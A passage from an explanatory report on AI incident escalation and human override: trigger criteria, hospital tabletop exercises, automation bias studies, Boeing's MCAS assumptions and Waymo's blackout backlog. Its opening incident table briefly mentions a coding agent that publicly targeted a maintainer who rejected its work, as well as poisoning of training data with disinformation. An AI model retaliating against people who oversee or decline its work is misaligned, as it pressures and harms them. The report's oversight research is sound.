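| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | The developer itself detected the campaign |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Thousands of users acted separately |
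| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | No single event set it off |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with generative AI | Escalate | Several linked incidents formed one campaign |
| A network of over 280 websites seeded AI training data with Kremlin-aligned disinformation | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33 percent of the time |
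| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | It was a near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody had identified the operator or the model |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | No action | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
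| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action | Military uses may be out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |

The exercise exposed several weaknesses in how existing rules define a trigger. Some rules require confirmed harm, but a developer who knows its model has been stolen cannot see what the thieves do with it, so it may have no reportable incident until it is too late. Rules that assess incidents one at a time miss harm that builds up from many small cases, like the Grok images. Legal wording can also be impossible to apply quickly. For example, the triggers in the EU's AI Act include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer on a night shift has no way to measure.

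For some incidents, the right rule would not have been enough because the person applying it would have lacked the data. The Russian campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them instead. The severity scales also had no adequate categories for manipulation or psychological harm and no way to give extra weight to harm to children.

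The most awkward result is the school-shooting case, the only one of the ten that is mainly about a failed escalation. The criteria exclude it at the first question because AI did not cause the harm. That may be correct for a system meant to summon international help, but a hospital would be wrong to copy the first question. Its model exists to detect deterioration that has other causes, so a missed page would never meet the criteria.

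Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently and suggest tabletop exercises with several kinds of participant as a further check. Even with more assessors, the test would give little indication of how many minor incidents would also meet the criteria, because all ten incidents were notable enough for someone to document them.

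### Too many calls or too few

Whether a trigger is usable depends on how often it fires falsely. Suppose loose sensor clips cause three mismatched oxygen readings a night in the hospital, and the feed really freezes once a year. If nurses phone the night manager about every mismatch, the manager gets about 1,100 false calls for each true one. Before long the manager will treat the calls the way the rapid-response nurse treats pages, and the trigger will no longer prompt a response.

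The hospital could instead wait for two mismatches within half an hour, a small version of Gomez and colleagues' rule for counting related incidents together. If the loose clips occur at random over a 12-hour night, this happens by chance on about one night in four, or some 85 nights a year. But waiting for a second mismatch delays the call. In the exercise, the first mismatch came at 02:00, 35 minutes after the freeze, and a call then would have brought the time budget to 95 minutes, within the 100-minute limit. The second ward phoned at 02:15, and waiting for it would have brought the total to 110 minutes, so treatment would have come 10 minutes too late.

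An intermediate step can avoid much of this conflict. After one mismatch, the nurse could check whether the readings of two other patients on the screen still move with their monitors. A frozen feed affects every patient, whereas a loose clip affects only one, so three minutes of checking would screen out most false calls and still leave two minutes of the time allowed. Where no such check exists, the trigger should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. A false call takes a few minutes of the night manager's time, while a missed one may lead to a death, so the trigger should be low, but not so low that people start ignoring calls. Gomez and colleagues reason similarly when they list weapons and stolen models for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.

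### Would anyone answer?

A discussion is good at exposing a missing trigger or owner. If the facilitator asks who may switch off the model and nobody in the room knows, the hospital does not need a second exercise to confirm the gap. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence. When a player says "I would call the night manager" and the night manager says "I would answer", they have shown only that both know the plan, because the night manager is sitting across the table with nothing else to do.

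Facilitators can make the discussion harder by removing a recipient, as the hospital's did with the on-call doctor. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes a consultant for energy companies who may tell players that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. This tests whether the plan has a deputy but not whether the deputy answers the call, the step that failed when a hotline for automated cars went unanswered in San Francisco.

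Load is especially easy to overlook because players usually describe one call at a time. Suppose the model shuts off, the ward screens go blank, and all 25 ward nurses phone the night manager to ask what has happened. If each call takes 3 minutes, the last nurse waits 72 minutes to get through, but the time budget allows only 10 minutes for telling everyone. A group message would avoid the queue, but it would work only if nurses at the bedside read it. The hospital could test this by sending one at 02:00 on an ordinary night and counting the replies within 10 minutes.

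## Will the people in charge override the system when it is wrong?

A message that reaches every nurse is useful only after somebody has decided to stop the model. In the hospital's exercise, the facilitator prompted that decision by announcing at 02:30 that the oxygen feed was stuck. On a real night nobody would announce it, and the staff would have to get through five steps by themselves:

1. Notice. The ward nurse sees that the bedside monitor and the model's screen disagree.
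2. Diagnose. The nurse or a technician works out that the feed has frozen, which makes every patient's score suspect.
3. Decide. Someone with authority judges that the wards are safer without the model.
4. Act in time. That person switches the model off before a patient comes to lasting harm.
5. Have a control that works. The switch really stops the model, and the staff can still do their work afterwards.

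An override has five steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. In practice, one busy night can cause several steps to fail together, so the overall success rate would probably be somewhat higher than 59 percent.

### "Operator intervenes"

A written analysis usually reduces all five steps to a single entry such as "operator intervenes". The correct response looks obvious to the analysts because they know which fault they are writing about and the procedure gives the response. They also rarely have data on how people behave when they encounter the fault without being told what it is. The entry still improves the row's detection rating, although nobody has watched an operator intervene.

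Boeing put pilots in a simulator for the 737 MAX, but its assumption that pilots would override faulty automation still failed. Software called MCAS, which was not AI, moved the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor could set it off. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then examined how Boeing had assessed the software.

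NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Boeing classed this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would deal with it promptly. It assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure, which includes using two switches to cut the power to the tail's motor and then trimming the aircraft by hand. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

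Boeing tested how pilots would respond to MCAS by moving the tail in a simulator as MCAS would have, without simulating a cause. In flight, the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to explain several problems at once, with different checklists, while the simulator pilots had only one.

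On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push with their own trim switches until the last few, which they did not fully cancel. They had noticed that something was wrong, but they did not cut the motor's power. The Ethiopian Airlines crew diagnosed the problem correctly. They discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. This stopped the fault, but the tail was still out of position, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, which was the easiest way to correct it. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the data suggest that the power was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

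The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of many simultaneous alerts on pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany it, and should change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating such assumptions and build them into certification. It also recommended that the FAA set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, require manufacturers to install these systems, and notify regulators abroad.

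The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and did not try to divide blame between the crews and the design. But its criticism of the simulator test does not depend on the final reports, because Boeing described what it had left out. A hospital could easily make the same mistake. If it tested nurses by changing one oxygen reading on a screen, it would recreate only one symptom of a frozen feed. Freezing the feed in a training copy of the system would produce mismatches at every bed, a pager that goes quiet and an alarm in a queue of 30, while a patient needed oxygen.

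### The effect of expecting a fault

Boeing's simulator pilots had fewer signals to interpret than a real crew. Players in a tabletop exercise have an even greater advantage, because they know from the invitation that something will go wrong. They also know that every scripted event matters, whereas most odd readings on a hospital ward come from loose sensor clips. The exercise therefore doesn't test whether players would notice a problem, and it makes the problem easier to diagnose.

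Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how much pilots' responses to an emergency depend on it appearing in a familiar form. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, with no AI involved. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when each emergency came in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, which a training record would not have shown.

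*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* says that Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether their pilots were in fact surprised, and it describes an experiment designed to fill that gap. Twenty airline pilots met the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator, in an order that varied between pilots. In one version, the experimenters told them they would stall on reaching a landmark. In the other, the pilots expected a test of sensory illusions, and the stall came a few seconds early, while they were looking down to rate how sick they felt. Questionnaires and physiological measurements confirmed that the second version surprised the pilots, and they followed the recovery procedure significantly less well in that version.

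Every pilot had practised eight recoveries shortly beforehand, four of them from stalls, so lack of practice does not explain the difference. Distraction might explain part of it, because the pilots were also looking away from their instruments when the unexpected stall came. Separating surprise from distraction matters little for a hospital, since a real fault would often happen when a nurse was both unprepared and busy with something else.

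### Silent failures

Many AI failures give no warning, so the person in charge has to notice them while watching a system that is nearly always right. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people do this job badly. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, including watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. Few people can stay alert to a process that almost never goes wrong, and those who seldom run it by hand lose the skill. More reliable automation can therefore leave operators less prepared to take over when it fails.

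George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, staged silent failures for 24 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car travelled along a two-lane road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. Drivers could steer but had no pedals. Each made one manual trip and eight automated ones, all under two minutes long. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as though its sensors had missed the motorcycle, and would hit the rider unless the driver intervened.

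The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel all the time, and each senses the other's force. In traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel hard enough to take over, and it gradually resumes once the driver has let go for a second. Drivers reacted faster in shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Some of that gap could come from the measurement, because the researchers detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. Safety margin is a fairer comparison, and the shortest time to collision was also longer in shared control, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. Keeping drivers actively steering seems to help them override the automation, though perhaps less than the reaction times suggest.

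The drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control over the car, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. An operator who says in a debrief that the system is easy to control may therefore still be slow to correct it.

These drivers had an advantage over people on the road. The experimenters had told them that the system was still in development and that they would need to intervene, and it then failed on every trip. After the second or third trip, they were presumably looking for the motorcycle. A driver who has had six months without trouble would probably react later. But a real driver could brake, and many cars sound a warning. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the group was small, young and mostly from one university.

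Time pressure also affects how people decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had 54 drivers with enough time and 54 under time pressure respond to an automated car's suggestions in a simulator. With more than about 3.5 seconds, drivers' choices came close to the best available, judged by how people value safety and saved time. With less, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always swerving to avoid a collision, whatever the car suggested. An analyst should therefore assume that an operator with two seconds to override a system will act on reflex.

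### Doctors and wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, can keep people from overriding a system when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

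Intensive-care doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses supposedly recommended by an AI system and could revise the choice. The researchers had written the six recommendations and made two of them unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. Finally, they asked whether the doctor would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

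Doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe ones, which would matter a great deal in practice because unsafe advice should be rare. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would stop about 8 of them and 287 safe ones, or about 35 needless overrides for each justified one. However, stopping a safe recommendation does not necessarily harm the patient, because nobody knows the ideal doses for sepsis and the doctor's choice may be just as good.

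Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors. Those doctors looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, or significantly more often at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have noticed the bad advice and rejected it without trying to find out what was wrong. Rejecting the advice is enough to protect one patient, but it would not reveal a frozen data feed that was distorting the advice for the whole ward.

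In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor faced, the nurse then argued for the AI's advice up to three times, following a script. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop.

Several features of the experiment made overriding easier than it would be at work. The doctors were under no time pressure, they had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, and the researchers asked them directly about stopping it. The unsafe doses were also extreme. Subtler errors probably get through more often, as the mammogram results suggest.

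A trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received error-free advice. About 70 percent of the doctors looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

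The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so some of the gap could reflect the help it got from that advice rather than automation bias. A group with no AI would have shown how the doctors performed on their own.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without access to an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant suggested diagnoses every time, but in some consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could not see them. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see them and 38.8 percent if they could not. Doctors therefore made many of the same mistakes without the AI's influence.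 The remaining difference of 17 points may be due to the AI, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include a correct diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

All these experiments concern advice that a doctor can see and reject. The hospital's model can also fail by sending no page, which leaves no advice to reject.

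### Building the surprise into an exercise

An exercise that tests overrides has to hide the fault among ordinary work. The hospital could run one-hour sessions on a training copy of the system, with fictional patients, and freeze the feed of oxygen readings in a quarter of the sessions. Staff would agree in advance that some sessions would contain a fault, without knowing which. Even that much warning makes people more alert than usual, so most sessions should have no fault. The faults should also vary, because if the feed always freezes, nurses will learn to check only the oxygen reading, much as airline pilots learn the standard form of an emergency.

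The workload has to be realistic too. The rapid-response nurse should be answering pages, most of them false alarms, and a colleague should phone with an unrelated question just as the feed freezes. Shift changes should have their own session. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by human operators concentrate in handovers and emergencies.

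Observers then count two kinds of error. Invented results for 40 sessions might look like this:

| | Staff switch the model off | Staff leave it running |
|---|---|---|
| Feed frozen (10 sessions) | 6 correct overrides | 4 missed overrides |
| Feed working (30 sessions) | 3 needless overrides | 27 correct decisions |

The staff missed 40 percent of the faults and switched off a working model in 10 percent of the other sessions. If they did the same on real nights, they would switch off a working model about 36 times a year, although the feed freezes only once a year. For each of these shutdowns, 25 nurses would spend 40 minutes scoring by hand, or about 600 hours of nursing a year in total.

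A hospital that counted only missed overrides could eliminate them by teaching nurses to distrust the model, but then nobody would use it. Needless overrides are common even without such teaching. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported in 2026 that in roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject, people override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

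Observers also need to know what staff would have done without the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that harmful changes are as visible as corrections. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography experiment that compared decisions before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI improved average accuracy if it was right more than about 26 percent of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold was about 42 percent. A higher average can still conceal harm, because one missed cancer may outweigh several corrected false alarms.

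For each missed override, the count should also record which step failed. Training in the quick check on two other patients could help if a nurse saw the mismatch and blamed a clip, but it will not help if the nurse never looked at the screen.

### Making overrides easier

People sometimes override a failing system even under very poor conditions. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor disagreement. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew countered it several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the tail's motor and then restored it, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed. Such successes are easy to overlook because investigators would probably never have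 studied this flight if the next one had not crashed. The success was also limited, because the next crew met the same fault even though the captain had reported several of the alerts to an engineer after landing.

The captain could experiment with the switches because he could reverse the override. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that AI systems should make such interventions easy. People should be able to see selected parts of what the system is doing, find the possible interventions on the screen, and start, end or revise one quickly. Herrmann also wants interventions to expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to switch the system back on. In the hospital, a button that paused the model on one ward would be easier to use than a switch for all 200 patients, since a wrong guess would do much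 less harm. But automatic expiry would be dangerous during a frozen feed, because the model would start showing reassuring scores again.

Better cues can help people decide when to distrust a system's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light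 would also fail if the other models shared the original model's mistake, and showing a green light for wrong advice might be worse than showing no light.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a fictitious tissue-sample task and concludes that people take on less of an AI's bias when they are warned. Warnings are unlikely to be enough by themselves, given that doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

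The hospital could also use methods from the experiments in which people did well. In Festor and colleagues' study, doctors chose a dose before seeing the AI's, and a nurse could record a quick impression of a patient before the score appears. That would keep the nurse involved in the judgement, as shared steering keeps a driver involved in driving, but it would add a task to every check.

When software can detect a fault, a better remedy is to make the failure visible. If the software blanked a patient's score whenever the oxygen reading had stayed exactly the same for half an hour, the nurse would see an empty box instead of a reassuring 38. Clearing old scores from the ward's screens would not expose a frozen feed, because the model keeps computing new scores from old readings.

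## Does the fallback hold when many things fail at once?

Checking that a fallback works for one patient provides little evidence that it will work for all of them at once. If the hospital's software blanks any score that relies on a stuck oxygen reading, a single faulty sensor removes one score from the ward screens, and one nurse can score that patient by hand in a few minutes. A frozen feed removes 200 scores, and replacing them by hand requires every nurse on the wards.

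### Four kinds of fallback

A failing system can stop, continue in a reduced form, hand the problem to a person, or give way to manual work. Each of these fallbacks uses a resource that can run short.

| Fallback | In the hospital | In an automated taxi | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Switch the model off | Pull over, or halt in the lane | A place or state in which stopping does no harm |
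| Degrade | Score from heart rate and breathing only, and mark the score as partial | Treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop | Enough good information for the simpler task |
| Hand to a person | Page the on-call doctor | Request an answer from a remote assistant | Someone free to respond |
| Manual work | Score on paper charts | Send a crew to drive or tow the car away | Staff with the time and skill, and a way to reach the problem |

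Automated taxis often combine stopping with handing over. When the software can't choose an action with enough confidence, the car waits and sends a request to remote assistance staff. This is sensible for one car, because waiting ten seconds at a junction annoys a few drivers, while a wrong move could kill someone. But if one event causes hundreds of cars to stop and request help, the same staff must handle all the requests, and the waiting cars block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need.

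Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has pressed for a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the stable state a car should reach when it cannot finish a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that can manage without human help.

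A common cause is an event that makes several parts fail together, and it can make backups far less reliable than they seem. Suppose the hospital can raise the alarm in three ways: the model's page to the rapid-response nurse, a repeat page to the doctor and a group message to the ward nurses. Each fails on one night in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one night in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If all three depend on one network that goes down on one night in 1,000, they fail together about once in three years.

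### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before the car proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

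In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble in the first hours of the power outage. At about 3 pm, it recalled some cars because its own buildings were losing power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking cars or recalling them to its depots.

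*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency departments on 13 February, reports that 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with the usual 2,785. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. These calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

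Fire department records identify three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on its route. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area of a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car then blocked a fire crew on its way there, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

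The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the blackout in its records. It also thinks the records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

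Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips, but hundreds of cars still had to return through the same dark junctions. In terms of the time budget, deciding to suspend the service took up to 55 minutes from the surge in requests, and carrying out that decision took at least another two hours.

The same fire created the need for the fallback and weakened it. It knocked out the traffic signals, which prompted the cars' requests, and it also cut power at Waymo's buildings, congested the streets that retrieval crews had to use and gave the emergency services more to do. An analysis that treated these problems as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all of them happening on one evening.

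### What the numbers count

Waymo at first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo's representative cited trade secrets at a hearing in January. Three weeks later the company disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", meaning stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to proceed.

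Some reports have mistaken the 1,593 stops for 1,593 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, repeats the error in its summary of a city hearing in March. There were only 829 cars in the area, so the average was nearly two stops per car. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once. Others may not have stopped at all. Waymo's count also includes stops for ordinary congestion and for other drivers' behaviour, so not every stop was at a dark signal.

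The counts of cars that people had to retrieve also differ, but only slightly. Waymo reported in its filing that "over 96%" of stoppages ended with the car driving on. The city inferred "as many as 64" manual retrievals from the remaining 4 percent. A Waymo spokesperson later told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders had moved cars in two other instances. SFCTA counts "at least 63" retrievals in all. The larger disagreement is over how many cars first responders moved, since the city documented at least four. Some of the 62 cars had parked out of the way, so the figure does not measure how many lanes were blocked.

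### How a queue tips over

The backlog of requests depended on how many people could answer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. KQED reported that Waymo "employs" 70, but the number employed must be larger because the service runs day and night. The 70 on duty cover every city and include a team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer would have been free to help cars at dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

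Months of ordinary records could make 70 assistants look like more than enough for 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs an assistant for two minutes every four hours, at unrelated times. On average, 25 assistants would be busy, and more than 45 would hardly ever be busy at once.

Suppose a blackout hits, all 70 assistants can help San Francisco, and each request still takes two minutes. Together they can clear 35 requests a minute. If each of the 829 cars meets a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one signal in ten, about 41 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by about six a minute. At one signal in twenty, about 21 arrive and no lasting backlog forms. The assistants fall behind when cars request confirmation at more than about one signal in twelve, so a modest difference in how cautious the software is determines whether they keep up.

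The backlog would not grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car meets no new signals. It levels off with 700 cars still moving, since they produce 35 requests a minute, the most the staff can clear. Of the 129 stationary cars, 70 are being helped by an assistant and 59 are in the queue, where the wait of a little under two minutes would be tolerable. But if each answer takes four minutes, perhaps because the junction is jammed and the assistant has to work out a path, the staff clear only 17.5 requests a minute. The fleet then settles with 350 cars moving and 479 stationary, and the wait in the queue rises to about 23 minutes. Doubling the time per answer nearly quadruples the number of stationary cars, which themselves cause jams.

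These assumptions show how a queue can grow faster than it is cleared, but they do not reconstruct what happened that evening. At the assumed rate, the fleet would have met 7,000 dark signals in 17 minutes, while the real fleet crossed about that many in the whole day. Answers also normally take much less than two minutes. In a letter of 17 February, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said the average was "a matter of seconds" and that its software resolves most questions before anyone replies.

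If instead all 7,000 crossings had fallen between 5 and 8 pm, each had led to a request and each answer had taken 20 seconds, thirteen assistants would have been enough. So the published figures do not explain the backlog. Perhaps very few assistants were free, answers took far longer than usual, or cars stuck in traffic sent repeated requests. With only ten assistants and two minutes per answer, a request at one crossing in seven would have been more than they could handle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator's staff questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

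The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith, writing before Waymo had explained what happened, suspected that the industry is poor at sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone. He also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping the car at the back of such a jam first achieves nothing, and a queue that treats every car separately cannot account for this.

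### Could anyone have found this beforehand?

An FMEA of a single car would probably have included the right failure but ranked it too low. The row might read "remote assistant answers late", with the effect that the car waits at a junction. A team could reasonably rate that 3 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and the product of 18 would put it at the bottom of the table. The table has no column for how many cars are waiting at once. To find the problem, the team would have to treat the fleet as the system and write a row for a function such as "answer every request within a minute". The effect of that function failing is a blocked city, so the severity rating would be much higher.

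STPA seems better suited to this case because it includes the people who run the fleet. Two control actions can come too late: an assistant confirming that a car may proceed, and a manager suspending the service. A manager might act late because of missing feedback, since someone has to see how many requests are waiting before deciding that there are too many. The analysts might also have noticed that a slow answer differs from a lost connection. According to Waymo's letter, its cars can drive on and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance, but on 20 December some cars kept waiting for slow answers.

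In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator could have announced that a third of the city's traffic lights were dark and that a 911 dispatcher had been on hold for ten minutes. This would have tested who may suspend the service and on what evidence, but it would not have revealed the queue for assistants unless somebody had calculated it beforehand. A player who proposes bringing in more assistants has to be able to say how many and how soon.

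It is fairer to judge by what people knew before 20 December than by hindsight, and they knew a good deal. Before California approved commercial robotaxi service in August 2023, San Francisco officials had flagged dozens of cases of cars stopping and blocking traffic, according to Fortune. A federal advisory committee recommended emergency scenario planning in late 2024. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, which is very close to what happened.

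The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. An exercise could have simply repeated that incident with more cars.

Some of the problems were harder to foresee. At the March hearing, Waymo's managers explained that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic. Waymo also wanted to finish trips in progress so that riders were not stranded. Suspending service early may also make riders less safe if they have to find another car, since Waymo reports in its letter that its cars have 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University,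 nonetheless told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as cars had trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

In November 2025, a month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days at a site and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. The announcement mentions no test of what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once. An audit like this can establish that trained staff follow sound procedures, but they may well have followed them on 20 December and still had more requests than they could handle.

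### What has changed since

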